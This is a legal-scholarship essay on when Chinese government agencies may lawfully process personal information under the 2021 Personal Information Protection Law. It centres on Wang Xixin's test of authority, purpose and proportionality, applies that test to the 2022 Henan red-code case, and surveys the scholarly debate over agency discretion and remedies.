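# Wang Xixin on when Chinese government agencies may lawfully process personal information

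## Government and personal information in Chinese law up to 2021

The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) is China's first general statute on personal information. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the country's legislature, adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It applies to both companies and public bodies. Under the law, "processing" covers collecting, storing, using, transferring, disclosing and deleting information about an identifiable person. Some English translations use "handling" instead.

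Wang Xixin, a professor of constitutional and administrative law at Peking University, argues that a government agency may lawfully process a person's information only if it has legal authority and a fixed purpose and can show that the processing is necessary. He turned these requirements into a three-step test in 2022. He also argues that the law should aim more at controlling public power than at collecting individual consent.

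Agencies already had some rules on personal information before 2021. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the main ones. The Civil Code of 2020 requires state organs and their staff to keep confidential the personal information they learn at work. Regulations of 2007 on open government information let people see official records about themselves and ask for corrections. The central government promoted sharing between departments to break up "information silos", relying on State Council measures of 2016 that DigiChina classes as policy, not law. Most of these rules dealt with leaks and errors, and had much less to do with whether an agency should have collected the information.

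### Why consent fits public bodies poorly

The PIPL lists consent first among its legal bases, and the official who presented the draft in October 2020 called "notice and consent" the core of its processing rules. Articles 14 to 16 require consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, allow people to withdraw it, and bar processors from refusing service to someone who withholds it unless the information is necessary for the service.

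A tax office, for example, cannot sensibly rely on consent to collect income records. Taxpayers cannot choose a different tax office, and if they are fined for refusing to hand over their records, signing a consent form shows only that they complied. If they were free to refuse, those with the most to hide would refuse first, and the office could not do its job.

A less obvious difficulty is that consent could enlarge an agency's powers. An office with no authority to collect fingerprints might ask everyone at the counter to sign a consent form. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, a constitutional argument for a right to personal information, Zhang Xiang (2022) holds that a state organ may not process personal information without express or implied authorisation in law, even if the person agrees. In *个人信息权的体系化解释*, a systematic reading of the same right, Wang Qinghua (2022) makes the milder point that ordinary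 consent may not be enough protection when the government is the processor.

Zhao Hong (2022), in *告知同意在政府履职行为中的适用与限制*, a study of notice and consent in government work, observes that people lose most of their control over their information when an agency no longer needs their consent, so the other limits on the agency become more important. Three of those limits recur throughout Wang Xixin's work.

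Statutory authority (职权法定) means that an agency has only the powers the law gives it. A vehicle registry's power to record who owns a car, for example, does not allow it to record the owner's illnesses.

Purpose limitation limits the use of personal information to a specific, stated purpose and to uses directly related to it. A health bureau that collects travel records to trace an infection should not pass them on to help someone recover debts.

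Proportionality requires that a measure serve its aim, be the least intrusive measure that does so, and not harm the individual more than the aim justifies. A library that needs to know whether a visitor is an adult can look at an identity card, so it does not need to store a scan of the visitor's face.

### What the PIPL requires of state organs

Article 33 applies the whole law to state organs, subject to a few special rules. State organs include legislatures, courts, procuratorates (public prosecutors) and military commissions, as well as the administrative agencies that Wang discusses. Article 37 extends the special rules to organisations that laws or regulations authorise to manage public affairs.

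The general principles therefore bind agencies too. Article 5 requires processing to be lawful, proper, necessary and in good faith, and it may not involve misleading, defrauding or coercing people. Article 6 requires processing to have a clear and reasonable purpose, relate directly to that purpose and use the method with the least impact on individual rights and interests. Collection must be limited to the minimum needed for the purpose.

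This wording became stricter in stages. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), published in the legislature's gazette, includes the law, the drafters' explanation and three committee reports. The first draft had no general principle of necessity. In April 2021 the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee responded to complaints about excessive collection by proposing the ban on coercion and the least-impact rule. In August it added necessity to the principles and rewrote Article 6, and two days later it added an explicit ban on over-collection. The August report lists complaints about mostly commercial abuses, including apps that collect too much data, price discrimination by algorithm and the illegal sale of data. The stricter wording also covers agencies because Article 33 applies the general rules to them, but the reports do not discuss how a least-impact rule would work for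 a police force or a welfare office.

Article 6 comes close to writing the proportionality test into the statute. Its "directly related" and "least impact" requirements match the first two parts of the test. It does not expressly state the third part, weighing the aim against the harm to the individual, which can only be inferred from the word "reasonable".

Article 13 then gives seven legal bases for processing:

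- the individual's consent;
- necessity for a contract with the individual, or for personnel management under lawful labour rules and collective contracts;
- necessity for performing statutory duties or obligations;
- necessity in a public health emergency, or to protect life, health or property in an emergency;
- news reporting and similar activity in the public interest, within reasonable limits;
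- reasonable use of information already lawfully public;
- other circumstances that laws or administrative regulations provide for.

A processor relying on any basis other than the first does not need consent. The third basis matters most for agencies, and it requires the duty to be "statutory" and the processing to be "necessary".

Article 34 repeats both conditions for state organs and adds to them. An organ processing information to perform its statutory duties must follow the powers and procedures set out in laws passed by the NPC or its Standing Committee, or in administrative regulations issued by the State Council (the central government). It may not exceed the scope and extent that its duties require. How much Article 34 restrains state organs depends on what those other laws contain, and Zhang finds that they contain little. Statutes such as the one on resident identity cards mostly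 require officials to keep information secret and have few rules on the other stages of processing.

Article 35 requires state organs to tell people about the processing of their personal information, with exceptions. Under Article 36, state organs must store the information in mainland China and need a security assessment before sending any of it abroad.

### What changed between the draft and the law

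The October 2020 draft treated state organs quite differently on paper. The comparison below uses DigiChina's translations of the draft, *Personal Information Protection Law (Draft)* (2020), and of the enacted law, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

| Matter | Draft of October 2020 | Final law of August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| State organs performing statutory duties | Notice and consent, unless the law required secrecy or asking would impede the duty (Art. 35) | Notice only, unless the law requires secrecy or waives notice, or notice would impede the duty (Art. 35) |
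| State organs publishing information or giving it to others | Forbidden without consent or a basis in law or administrative regulations (Art. 36) | No special rule |
| Consent where another legal basis applies | No general sentence | Not required (Art. 13, second paragraph) |
| Individual's right to see and copy records | Exception where the law required secrecy or waived notice (Art. 45) | Further exception where notice would impede a state organ's duty (Art. 45) |

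Removing the consent requirement from Article 35 may have mattered least of all the changes, though it looks like the largest. The draft contradicted itself. Its Article 13 already allowed processing without consent where a statutory duty made it necessary, but its Article 35 required state organs performing statutory duties to get consent. Article 35 also exempted any organ that consent would have hindered. The final text removes the contradiction and no longer presents processing as a choice when people could rarely refuse it.

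The removal of draft Article 36 is harder to dismiss. In a January 2021 analysis, DigiChina read "others" in that article as including other state organs, so an agency would have needed consent or a legal basis to give its files to another agency. DigiChina also noted that the draft's consent rules could inhibit sharing within government, which then relied on policy documents. The nearest replacement in the final law is Article 23, which requires any processor to notify people and get their separate consent before giving their information to another processor. But the second paragraph of Article 13 appears to lift the consent requirement whenever a statutory duty makes the transfer necessary. The agency would still have to give notice and comply with the purpose rule in Article 6 and the limits in Article 34. Zhao reads the exemption more narrowly and holds that some government processing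 still needs consent, especially when the information is sensitive.

The change to Article 45 has received too little attention. When an agency withholds notice because giving it would interfere with the agency's work, the person concerned now also loses the right to see the file, which would be the easiest way to find out whether the agency had a good reason.

None of the three committee reports explains these changes. They discuss apps, platforms and the information of the dead at length, and also mention "some wording changes". The published record does not show whether the legislators thought consent to state processing was meaningless or merely inconvenient for the state.

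### Tools against processors, or control over data

Late in the drafting, in August 2021, the committee agreed to add the words "according to the Constitution" to Article 1. It explained the change by citing the constitutional clauses on human rights, personal dignity and the freedom and secrecy of correspondence. Scholars had been arguing over whether personal information protection belonged to civil law, which governs relations between private parties, or to public law, and the addition favoured the public-law side.

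Zhang reports that in early 2021, before the law passed, Wang argued that the system should rest on a constitutional right to the protection of personal information, and that scholars should stop treating a civil right as its foundation. He and Peng Chun based the constitutional right on Article 38 of the Constitution, which concerns personal dignity. On this view, the state has a duty to protect individuals from those who process their information, and it is itself one of the largest processors.

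The fullest statement of what this means for individual rights is *The Bundle of Personal Information Rights from the Perspective of State Protection*, an article Wang published in late 2021. It covers the rights to know, decide, consult, copy, correct and delete. Wang thinks the state creates these rights in carrying out its protection duty. Individuals use them to check processors, and the state uses them as part of its strategy for regulating processors. Chinese civil lawyers usually understand them as parts of one private right that expresses the individual's autonomy and control, which Wang thinks mistakes both their source and their purpose. He would therefore judge the rights by whether they help people to know what is happening, take part and negotiate, and by whether they divide rights and obligations reasonably between individuals and processors.

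If a woman's social insurance file wrongly lists her as employed, on Wang's reading she can demand a correction because an agency working from false records may harm her, and because her demand holds the agency to its duty of accuracy. Her right to a correction does not depend on owning the data. Her failure to object would not make an unauthorised file lawful, since the agency's authority does not come from her.

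The civil-law view starts from individuals' control over their personal information. Zhang quotes two of its leading proponents. Wang Liming holds that individuals have an exclusive right of control and that others must in principle get their consent, while Yang Lixin calls the right absolute. Some civil lawyers recognise only a protected interest rather than a right. Wang Liming and Ding Xiaodong (2021), in *On the Highlights, Characteristics and Application of Personal Information Protection Law*, treat the Civil Code as the PIPL's foundation and want courts to apply the two together.

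The PIPL gives some support to the view that individuals control their personal information. Article 44 grants a right to "decide" and to limit or refuse processing by others, and Wang Qinghua, who agrees that the PIPL is public law, still describes its rights as giving individuals comprehensive control. But Article 44 does not apply where laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise, and Article 13 lets an agency with a statutory duty process personal information without consent. The control view therefore describes a person's position before a government agency badly, whatever its merits for a shopping app.

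A weakness of Wang's reading is that if the rights are tools the state grants, it is unclear what claim a person has against a state that would prefer not to grant them. Zhu Zhen (2022) makes a version of this objection in *捍卫权利模式*, a defence of the rights model. Zhu argues that the duty behind a right to "be protected" is not owed to the particular individual, so such a right cannot secure dignity and freedom as a true right does.

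Li Haiping, in *Rethinking and Reshaping the Theory of State's Obligation to Protect Personal Information*, criticises the state protection duty theory more broadly. Chinese and German constitutional scholars both distinguish objective law, the duties that bind the state whether or not anyone can claim their performance, from subjective rights, the claims that a particular person can make. Li argues that the theory gets the relation between the two wrong when it labels the fundamental right to personal information "objective law". In Li's view, the theory also confuses whether a norm binds someone with what results from it when it gives this right only "indirect effect" on private companies. Li further argues that the theory cannot explain why private processors bear public-law duties, of which the PIPL contains many, such as the regular compliance audits in Article 54. Li would keep the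 protection duty but recognise its positive side, the claim to the state's help, as a subjective right, and would moderately extend the right's reach.

The objection about private processors barely weakens Wang's account of agencies, because agencies have public-law duties under any theory. His account also suggests a partial answer for companies, since a state that must protect people can regulate those who endanger them, as it does with factories. The objection about objective law is more serious, because a duty does little to restrain a public body if no one can claim its performance.

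The statute gives individuals more power to enforce their rights than the theory's vocabulary suggests. The day before the vote, the committee proposed a sentence, now in Article 50, allowing individuals to sue a processor that refuses a request to exercise their rights. Wang Qinghua notes that such a suit against a state organ is an administrative lawsuit. Han Siyang (2023), in *个人信息保护中的主观公权利*, builds on provisions of this kind to argue for subjective rights in administrative law, which a person could assert directly against the agency processing their information. Although the theory calls individuals' rights tools, being able to enforce them in court already brings them close to what Li and Han argue for.

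## Wang's test of lawful processing, 2022

The PIPL lets an agency process personal information when a "statutory duty" makes it "necessary", but defines neither term. Liu Shaoyu's 2023 study of risk regulation in digital government, *数字政府建设中个人信息保护的风险规制路径*, criticises the law for covering companies and public bodies together, which leaves the public sector without enough specific guidance. Wang's 2022 article *行政机关处理个人信息活动的合法性分析框架* had already proposed a way to fill this gap, with a framework for analysing whether agencies process personal information lawfully.

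Under Wang's test, an agency must meet three requirements: authority, purpose and proportionality. A database built without legal authority is unlawful even if it is useful. The readings of particular PIPL articles under each heading are based on the statute's wording and are Wang's only where he is named.

### Authority

Chinese administrative law distinguishes an agency's duties from its powers. A city health bureau may have a duty to prevent disease without having the power to demand everyone's phone location records. Article 13 of the PIPL mentions only duties, but Article 34 also requires state organs to follow the "powers and procedures provided in laws or administrative regulations" (Creemers and Webster 2021, *Translation*). A general assignment of duties therefore seems insufficient. The agency must point to a power and follow whatever procedure comes with it.

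Article 34 does not require an agency's statutory power to mention personal information. If a statute requires a tax office to assess income tax, the power to read income records is implicit. Requiring express wording would make much ordinary administration unlawful, because few Chinese statutes regulate processing in detail. But if every duty implied a power to collect any information that might help, Article 34 would not limit what agencies collect. A workable middle course is to imply only the powers essential to the task, and to expect clearer wording for fingerprints or location histories than for names and addresses.

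Zhao adds that the inquiry should start from the function an agency is performing, not the kind of body it is. For example, a tax office that scans faces at the door of its staff gym is not assessing tax. Hu Dawei (2023), in *Legal Logic and Normative Framework*, a study of public access to state archives, proposes detailed lists of statutory duties, backed by procedures, as a practical aid. Outsiders could use these lists to check an agency's claim of authority, provided the lists only record powers already found in legislation.

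The rank of the rule also matters. Article 34 names only national laws and the State Council's administrative regulations, not local regulations, ministry rules or the policy notices that much Chinese administration relies on. Article 37 uses a broader phrase, allowing "laws and regulations" to authorise an organisation to manage public affairs, and in Chinese legal usage that phrase includes local regulations. A provincial regulation could therefore bring an organisation under the state-organ rules without being enough to give it powers to process personal information. On a strict reading, a city that creates a new database by notice alone fails this part of the test.

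### Purpose

An agency with a relevant power must next state its purpose for using the information. Article 6 does not define how specific a "clear and reasonable" purpose must be. A purpose such as "social governance" would cover almost anything a government does. A good check is whether an official could tell from the stated purpose which records the agency does not need. "Deciding which children live in a primary school's catchment area" passes, since the education office needs addresses and dates of birth but not records of the parents' debts.

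The standard is higher for sensitive information, which Article 28 defines as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. This includes biometric, medical and financial account data, location tracking, religious belief and anything about children under 14. Processing it requires a "specific" purpose, a real need and strict protective measures. Nearly all health, welfare and school records fall into these categories, so many agencies will usually have to meet the higher standard.

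The statute itself sets the purpose for which cameras and identity-recognition equipment may be used in public places. Article 26 allows them only as needed for public security, and bars using the images for anything else without the person's separate consent.

Reusing personal information for a new purpose is more difficult. Article 14 requires a company that relies on consent to ask again when it changes its purpose. That rule does not restrain an agency that never needed consent, and the PIPL has no equivalent for agencies. Article 17 requires notice of the change, but notice alone cannot make the new use lawful. The agency would have to go through Wang's test again, first finding a power that covers the new purpose and then showing that the new use is necessary.

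Suppose the education office wants to use pupils' addresses to trace parents who owe local taxes. It cannot, because it has no power to collect taxes. If it wants to use them to plan a school bus route, the answer depends on whether its power over school places extends to getting children to school. If it does, the new use may be close enough to the original purpose to need only a notice. If transport belongs to another office under another statute, using the addresses for the bus route needs separate legal authority.

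### Proportionality

Even an authorised agency with a clear purpose can collect too much. The three parts of proportionality build on the limits in Articles 6 and 34. Each part applies to the type and amount of information and to how long the agency keeps it. The table applies them to an imaginary welfare office that pays poor households a small winter heating allowance.

| | Serves the aim? | Anything less intrusive? | Worth the cost to the person? |
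|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Income records help to identify poor households; medical records do not | A yes-or-no answer from the tax office could replace the income figure | Bank transactions would expose a family's purchases for the sake of a small payment |
| Amount | Income for the qualifying year is relevant; income from ten years ago is not | The office can check applicants only, without screening the whole city | Checking every relative's income might catch a few more false claims but would burden many honest families |
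| Retention | The office needs the file while it pays the allowance and hears appeals | It can then keep a payment record for auditors and delete the supporting documents | A permanent register of poor families could embarrass them for years, with little benefit to the office |

Under Article 19, the default for the last row is the shortest retention period necessary for the purpose. Another law or administrative regulation can override this default and set a longer period than the agency could have justified by itself.

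The wording of the PIPL gives the least support to weighing the aim against the harm, but scholars working on different problems read this requirement into the law. Hu takes "necessary" to mean, for archives, effective, least harmful and balanced between risk and benefit. Zhang Qianwen (2023), in *The Principle of Proportionality Limit of Personal Information Protection in Opening Government Data*, applies the same three requirements to publishing government datasets, drawing on European practice. Zhang proposes clearer legislative authority to make publication a suitable measure, legal and technical controls to make it less intrusive, and data classification to keep it balanced.

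The test also requires an account of which individual interests to weigh. Wang gives one in *The Three-level Frame and Protection Mechanism of Personal Information Rights and Interests* (2021), though not as part of this test. He identifies four interests that processing puts at risk: autonomy, an undisturbed life, fair treatment and the security of information. The heating-allowance register threatens fair treatment if a landlord sees it and turns a family away, even if every entry is accurate and nobody has hacked the system.

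Wang's test also puts the burden of showing necessity on the agency. In some cases, the PIPL requires a written assessment of necessity. Under Articles 55 and 56, processors must assess whether the processing is necessary and how it affects individuals before handling sensitive information or making automated decisions, and they must keep the report for at least three years. However, the agency writes its own assessment, and these articles do not require it to publish the result.

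### What notice and consent can do

Because Wang makes legal authority a condition of all lawful processing by agencies, consent cannot replace it.

The text of the PIPL can be read against Wang's position. Article 13 lists consent as a sufficient basis, and Article 33 applies the general rules to state organs. An agency could claim that a signed consent form is enough, and that Article 34 does not apply because it governs only processing in performance of statutory duties. But an agency acting outside its duties would then escape a limit that binds it when it acts within them. This is a strong reason to prefer Wang's position, although some scholars give consent a larger role.

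Consent still has a use where the agency has the power to offer something and the person is free to decline it. For example, a passport office might offer to text people when their passports are about to expire. It does not need a mobile number to issue a passport, so it should still issue one to people who refuse the reminder. Article 29 requires separate consent for processing sensitive information, but scholars disagree about how far the statutory-duty basis removes that requirement.

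Notice does not create authority either, but it gives people facts they can use to challenge an agency. Article 17 requires the agency to tell them who is processing their information, for what purpose and by what method, which categories it covers, how long it will be kept and how to exercise their rights. For sensitive information, the agency must also explain under Article 30 why the processing is necessary and how it affects them. Most of these facts help people judge whether the agency meets the purpose and proportionality requirements. But unlike the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, Article 17 does not require an agency to name the law that gives it the power to process the information, so a person could receive a complete notice and still not know whether the agency meets Wang's first requirement.

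Article 35 also lets an agency withhold notice that would impede its duties. This exception depends on a statutory duty, so an agency without authority should not be able to use it, but the person who might object has not been notified.

### The Henan red codes

China's health codes gave each user a red, yellow or green QR code that indicated their risk of carrying COVID-19. A red code could keep its holder off trains and out of buildings. In *健康码*, a Peking University teaching case, Zhang Ying and Ma Yingying (2023) describe how the system combined data from many databases, and they credit this with making epidemic control more precise.

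In June 2022, depositors who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and their health codes turned red. On 22 June the city's discipline inspection and supervision authorities announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code when they came to Zhengzhou. The other 871 were not in the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them.

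The authorities punished five officials and found that two of them had decided on the red codes without authorisation. The most senior, a deputy head of the city's political and legal affairs commission, lost his party and government posts. One official was demoted and three received demerits.

Wang discusses the case in *China* (2026), a survey of the country's law on automated government decisions, but does not apply his three requirements to it. The application below is therefore not his.

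The epidemic-control officials had authority to turn a health code red only in the loose sense that they ran the codes. Any such power existed to control infection and did not extend to people who merely wanted their money back. Zheng Youran (2024), in *Legalization of Personal Information Collection in Public Health Emergencies*, accepts that public bodies may depart temporarily from the ordinary rules on personal information in an emergency, but insists that the rule of law still binds them. The emergency basis in Article 13 would not have helped the officials, because it covers only processing necessary for the emergency. It is doubtful whether a city's health-code rules had the rank that Article 34 requires, but the officials' decision was unauthorised even if they did.

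Even if a court described the power broadly and found that the officials had it, their use of the system would still fail the purpose requirement. The system processed health and travel information to find people who might spread a virus. The officials used it to stop a protest, and to do so they had to pick out people by their bank deposits, which have no bearing on infection. Keeping order at a demonstration is a separate purpose, governed by the 1989 law on assemblies, processions and demonstrations, which gives the police the power to decide on applications. A health-code office cannot exercise that power, and the police would have had to follow the procedures for using it.

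Proportionality should not arise once the purpose has failed, since there is no legitimate aim to weigh. Judged against the official aim of epidemic control, the red codes fail every part anyway:

- Marking people red because they had deposits in certain banks did nothing to find infections, and it made the system's information less accurate.
- If officials had genuinely suspected infection, they could have asked for a test. For the 871 people outside Zhengzhou, a visit to the city could not even have been the reason for concern.
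- The depositors lost freedom of movement and access to public places, with no health benefit to set against the loss.

The type of information makes this worse, because medical data and location tracking are both sensitive under Article 28. The amount was also excessive, because a health system did not need bank details. Retention matters less here, since the red codes were unlawful from the start, but any list of depositors made to issue them should have been deleted.

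Notice and consent do not make the officials' actions lawful. Anyone who agreed to use a health code agreed to its use for infection control, and no agreement could have given the officials the power to block protesters. The red colour also indicated a false reason for the restriction, which conflicts with Article 5's ban on misleading processing.

Wang calls the case the most notable instance of public accountability in this field, but writes that the demotion of "only a few low-ranking officials" made the PIPL look "more or less powerless" against the state. He considers implementation the biggest difficulty. "Low-ranking" somewhat understates the position of one official, the deputy head of a city commission that oversees the police and courts. Still, the depositors' case was about as clear as such cases get, and the punishments followed a public outcry.

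The PIPL's penalties explain part of that difficulty. Under Article 68, when a state organ breaches its duties, a superior organ or a data protection authority orders it to correct the breach, and the officials responsible are subject to discipline. Article 68 has no equivalent to the large fines in Article 66, which can reach 5% of a company's annual turnover.

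## The dispute over agency discretion, 2021 to 2025

The Henan officials had neither authority nor an honest purpose. Most arguments about government data, however, concern agencies that want to use records they already hold in useful new ways that their statutes do not mention. Some Chinese scholars would give these agencies more discretion than Wang does, and others would add further limits.

### The case for more room

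Legislators cannot list every use of data in advance. Yu Lingyun (2022) observes in *数字政府的法治建构*, a study of digital government and the rule of law, that government technology developed before the rules did. Central and local governments promoted it through plans, opinions and work programmes, so a strict reading of Article 34 could make much of China's digital government unlawful until the legislature passes the necessary rules.

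Liu Shaoyu makes a fuller case for flexibility. Analysts of large datasets often find uses that nobody foresaw when the data was collected, and a rule that ties records to their original purpose blocks those uses. Government policy also makes sharing between departments the norm, and a "once only" principle spares people from giving the same information to several offices. But each office has its own purpose, so some scholars whom Liu cites see a conflict between "once only" and purpose limitation. A strict rule also burdens ordinary people. For example, a widow who has registered her husband's death may have to prove his death again to the pension office and the housing office.

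Even Zhao, who wants tight limits, accepts that records have almost no value until they are combined, and that a rigid ban on reuse would waste that value. European law is more relaxed about reuse. Zhao lists the factors in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for deciding whether a processor may reuse information: the link between the old and new purposes, the circumstances of collection, the nature of the information, the likely consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. The EU has a separate directive for police and criminal justice. Liu reports a view that this directive abandons purpose limitation altogether, because reuse must be lawful and necessary but need not be compatible with the original purpose.

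In *比例原则的适用范围与限度*, a study of the scope and limits of proportionality, Mei Yang (2020) argues that the principle suits the normal exercise of administrative power, but that its requirements to choose the least harmful measure and balance interests should apply only to a limited extent in an emergency, because an official facing an epidemic cannot compare every alternative before acting.

Accepting Mei's argument would loosen only Wang's proportionality requirement. An agency in an emergency would still need the legal power to act. It would also need a proper purpose, because Mei does not count the legitimacy of the aim as part of proportionality and Wang also treats purpose separately.

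Few of these scholars respond to Wang's 2022 test. Mei's, Liu Quan's and Zhao's articles were all published before it. Zhao and Han Siyang dispute Wang by name, but over his 2021 work on the state's protection duty. Liu Shaoyu cites the 2022 article in agreement, for its description of the PIPL as "symbolic legislation", and also borrows Wang's idea that individual rights are tools of regulation. The scholars do disagree about discretion, but this mostly has to be inferred by comparing their positions.

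### Expectations, risk and graded controls

In *On the Principle of Legality, Legitimacy and Necessity of Personal Information Processing*, Liu Quan (2021) would allow processors to adjust their original purpose within the individual's reasonable expectations, to get the most social value from personal information. Under this approach, processors must still choose the least harmful means and keep the information secure. Liu Quan discusses processors in general and treats these principles as applications of proportionality in private law, so extending the argument to agencies requires further reasoning.

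Suppose a city housing office wants to give the ambulance service the names of its tenants over 80 before a heatwave. Most tenants would probably expect this, or at least not mind, and Liu Quan's test would allow it. Under Wang's test, the housing office would also need a power to disclose the names, and the ambulance service a power to collect them.

People's expectations are an unreliable standard for government because they depend on what government habitually does. If agencies share all the personal information they hold, people will come to expect it, and a test based on expectations will then permit it.

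Liu Shaoyu thinks the PIPL's rules, which came from the private sector, fit government badly because agencies serve public aims, hold power over people and increasingly work together. Liu's more ambitious proposal is to vary the rules with the degree of coercion, from policing to services. Following the legal scholar Peng Chun, Liu would leave some room for consent when the government acts like a private party. In *Research on the Privacy Protection of Personal Information Handled by State Agencies* (2022), Zhu Chengbin and Cao Wenbing also argue for specific duties for state organs.

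Liu proposes risk regulation. Individual rights would set a fixed minimum, and above it each agency would weigh the risks and benefits of a particular use and choose safeguards accordingly. Agencies would appoint data protection officers, assess the impact of their projects, explain the risks to the public and pilot new technologies. Technical standards and other "soft law" (guidance without the force of legislation) would fill gaps in the statute. Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护*, similarly argues that the law should make controlling social risk a main aim, match controls to the risk and otherwise let information flow.

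Liu would still limit agencies' discretion. For counter-terrorism, where many lives may be at stake, Liu would relax purpose limitation but keep proportionality and the requirement of a legislative basis. Facial recognition would require strict precaution because its harms are uncertain and may be irreversible. In policing and criminal justice, Liu would forbid using standards to make any rules on personal information.

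This last limit is a large concession to Wang's side. If a technical standard cannot authorise the police to process information, it is hard to see why one should authorise a welfare office, whose decisions can leave a family without income. Article 34 does not distinguish between agencies in this way. Pilot programmes need legal authority as much as permanent ones do, because they also use real people's records. Soft law is more useful for proportionality, where a standard can set how long officials keep a file or who may open it.

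Wang's later work contains an answer to this kind of proposal. In *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑*, an article on how digital government redistributes administrative power, Wang (2025) treats statute as the foundation of agencies' powers and adds procedure and traceable responsibility as safeguards. He wants agencies to adapt how they use their powers to new conditions, but he allows no flexibility in where those powers come from.

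Ma Yun (2024) takes a middle position in *The Structure and Boundary of Government's Power of Data Collection from Platforms*. Agencies get data from online platforms by demanding particular records, requiring regular reports or connecting directly to a company's systems. Ma finds that these practices mix traditional investigation and inspection with new kinds of power, which makes their legal basis hard to identify. Ma would consider who wants the data, why, and how they would get it, and then set the procedure and the standard of review according to the risk to individuals and the burden on the platform.

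For example, a market regulator investigating one restaurant might ask a delivery platform for that restaurant's orders. A permanent connection showing every customer's address and meals would be far more intrusive, and Ma's approach would subject it to much stricter controls. This grading fits well with Wang's proportionality requirement. It is less useful for deciding whether the agency has legal authority to collect the data, because a power to inspect a business does not obviously include a permanent feed of its customers' data, however careful the procedure.

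### Zhao's stricter reading

Zhao's main contribution is an account of when a statute that does not mention personal information still authorises an agency to process it. Some statutes explicitly authorise agencies to collect such information. The Criminal Procedure Law allows investigators to take fingerprints and collect blood and urine samples, and the law on identity cards requires applicants to register their fingerprints. Other statutes grant a power that officials could not exercise without personal information. Police who may stop and question a suspect must be able to ask for a name, so Zhao treats the power to process that information as part of the power to stop and question.

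Cases are difficult when data processing is only one way for an agency to do its job, or when the government works with a company. Zhao's examples are facial recognition and the health codes. In such cases, the general statutory duty alone is not enough, and Zhao would consider context, purpose limitation and proportionality before exempting the agency from consent.

Zhao's account is a good reply to the complaint that statutes cannot list every use, but agencies will be tempted to claim that every convenient database is essential.

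Zhao ties the exemption from consent to the power exercised, so the exemption can also cover private bodies. Banks checking customers under anti-money-laundering rules and hotels registering guests are performing legal duties, so they do not need consent for that processing.

Zhao starts from the view that the special consent rules for sensitive information should apply to agencies as they do to companies. But where consent would conflict with a public duty, Zhao accepts an exemption if the agency meets the higher standard in Article 28. Zhao also doubts that people can consent freely to a body with power over them, yet concludes that asking for consent where possible remains the safest course. These views are consistent only if consent is an extra safeguard on top of legal authority. Wang could accept consent in that role, because he rejects it only as a substitute for authority.

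Zhao goes too far on reuse. To prevent "function creep", the gradual spread of information to purposes nobody agreed to, Zhao reads the PIPL as requiring agencies as well as companies to get fresh consent for any new purpose. A benefits office that came across evidence of fraud would then need the suspect's permission to send it to investigators. This conflicts with Zhao's own reason for exempting agencies from consent, which is that suspects could otherwise hide or destroy evidence. Applying Wang's test again to the new purpose avoids this problem, because whether the office could share the evidence would depend on the investigators' legal powers.

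Zhao criticises Wang by name for treating informational self-determination, a person's right to decide who knows what about them, as an exclusive private right. Zhao argues that it is also a constitutional right, which applies first against the state and need not be absolute. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised the right in its census ruling, it added that people must accept limits for pressing public interests. Zhao therefore considers notice important even where consent does not apply, because giving notice treats the person as more than an object of data processing.

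Zhao illustrates Article 35's exception to the notice requirement with a tax inspection, where a warning would let the taxpayer move or destroy the accounts. The exception makes sense there, but the agency itself decides when to use it, and Zhao considers the legal control over that decision rather loose.

### Who checks the agencies

Under Article 68, one part of the government supervises another, though the article also provides for disciplining staff of the data protection authorities who neglect their duties or abuse their powers. China has no independent data protection regulator, and Liu Shaoyu argues that the existing authorities should supervise governments at every level.

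In Europe, outside regulators have ordered public bodies to correct their data practices. Liu reports that in May 2022 the French authority gave 22 municipalities four months to appoint data protection officers. Earlier that year, the EU's data protection supervisor told Europol, the EU police agency, to delete personal data unconnected with crime. Liu also admits that internal risk management can become a paper exercise, as it has at American internet companies with elaborate compliance systems and repeated data scandals. Agencies that assess their own risks will be tempted to treat the task the same way. Wang Mingmin (2024), in *自动化行政中的个人信息治理*, a study of personal information in automated administration, also relies on agencies to regulate themselves, but wants outside legal rules to push them to do so.

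Han would give more of this work to individuals. In a 2021 article, Wang favours protection through public power over protection through private rights, because individuals struggle to win civil suits against powerful processors. Han replies that this is an objection to relying on private-law rights alone, and that a regulator with little motive to act may gain one when a citizen can take it to court. Wang's position is close to this, since in another 2021 article, which Han quotes, Wang calls for individuals to take part in regulation alongside the state.

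Chinese courts hear an administrative lawsuit only if the plaintiff has an "interest" in the agency's act. Han finds that term too uncertain and would supplement it with a German test of whether the rule in question protects the plaintiff's own interests as well as the public's. A person whose information an agency processes can already sue, but the test also affects who wins. In a 2017 ruling, the Supreme People's Court said that an agency does not act unlawfully by ignoring an interest it has no duty to consider.

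Han finds rights of this kind in the PIPL's general rules on processing, its chapter on individual rights and its chapter on processors' duties. Han excludes the section on state organs, reasoning that it protects no particular person's interests. This exclusion is a problem for Wang's test because the section contains Article 34, the clearest statutory support for his authority requirement. A plaintiff could still rely on Article 13, since an agency acting beyond its statutory duty is not exempt from obtaining consent. Han's exclusion also seems too broad, because Article 35, in the same section, imposes a duty of notice that plainly serves the person notified.

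Compensation is another possible remedy. Article 69 of the law as adopted makes a processor liable for damage unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This helps people who cannot see how an agency handles their data. But the article measures damages mainly by the person's loss or the processor's gain, and an agency that keeps a file too long may cause no loss that can be valued in money. The article also does not specify how a claim fits with the State Compensation Law, which covers harm from the exercise of public power.

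Prosecutors can act when individuals do not. Article 70 lets prosecutors, consumer organisations and bodies chosen by the national internet regulator sue a processor whose unlawful processing harms many people. Prosecutors can also bring an administrative public-interest suit against an agency that neglects its duties, after sending it a recommendation. Yan Jingjing (2026) reports in the newspaper *Procuratorate Daily* that prosecutors handled 118,000 administrative public-interest cases in the first eleven months of 2025. Recipients corrected the problem after 97.3% of all public-interest recommendations. Prosecutors filed 6,595 suits over problems that were not corrected, and courts supported 99.8% of them. These figures cover every field, so they show that the procedure is usually effective but not how often prosecutors use it for personal information.

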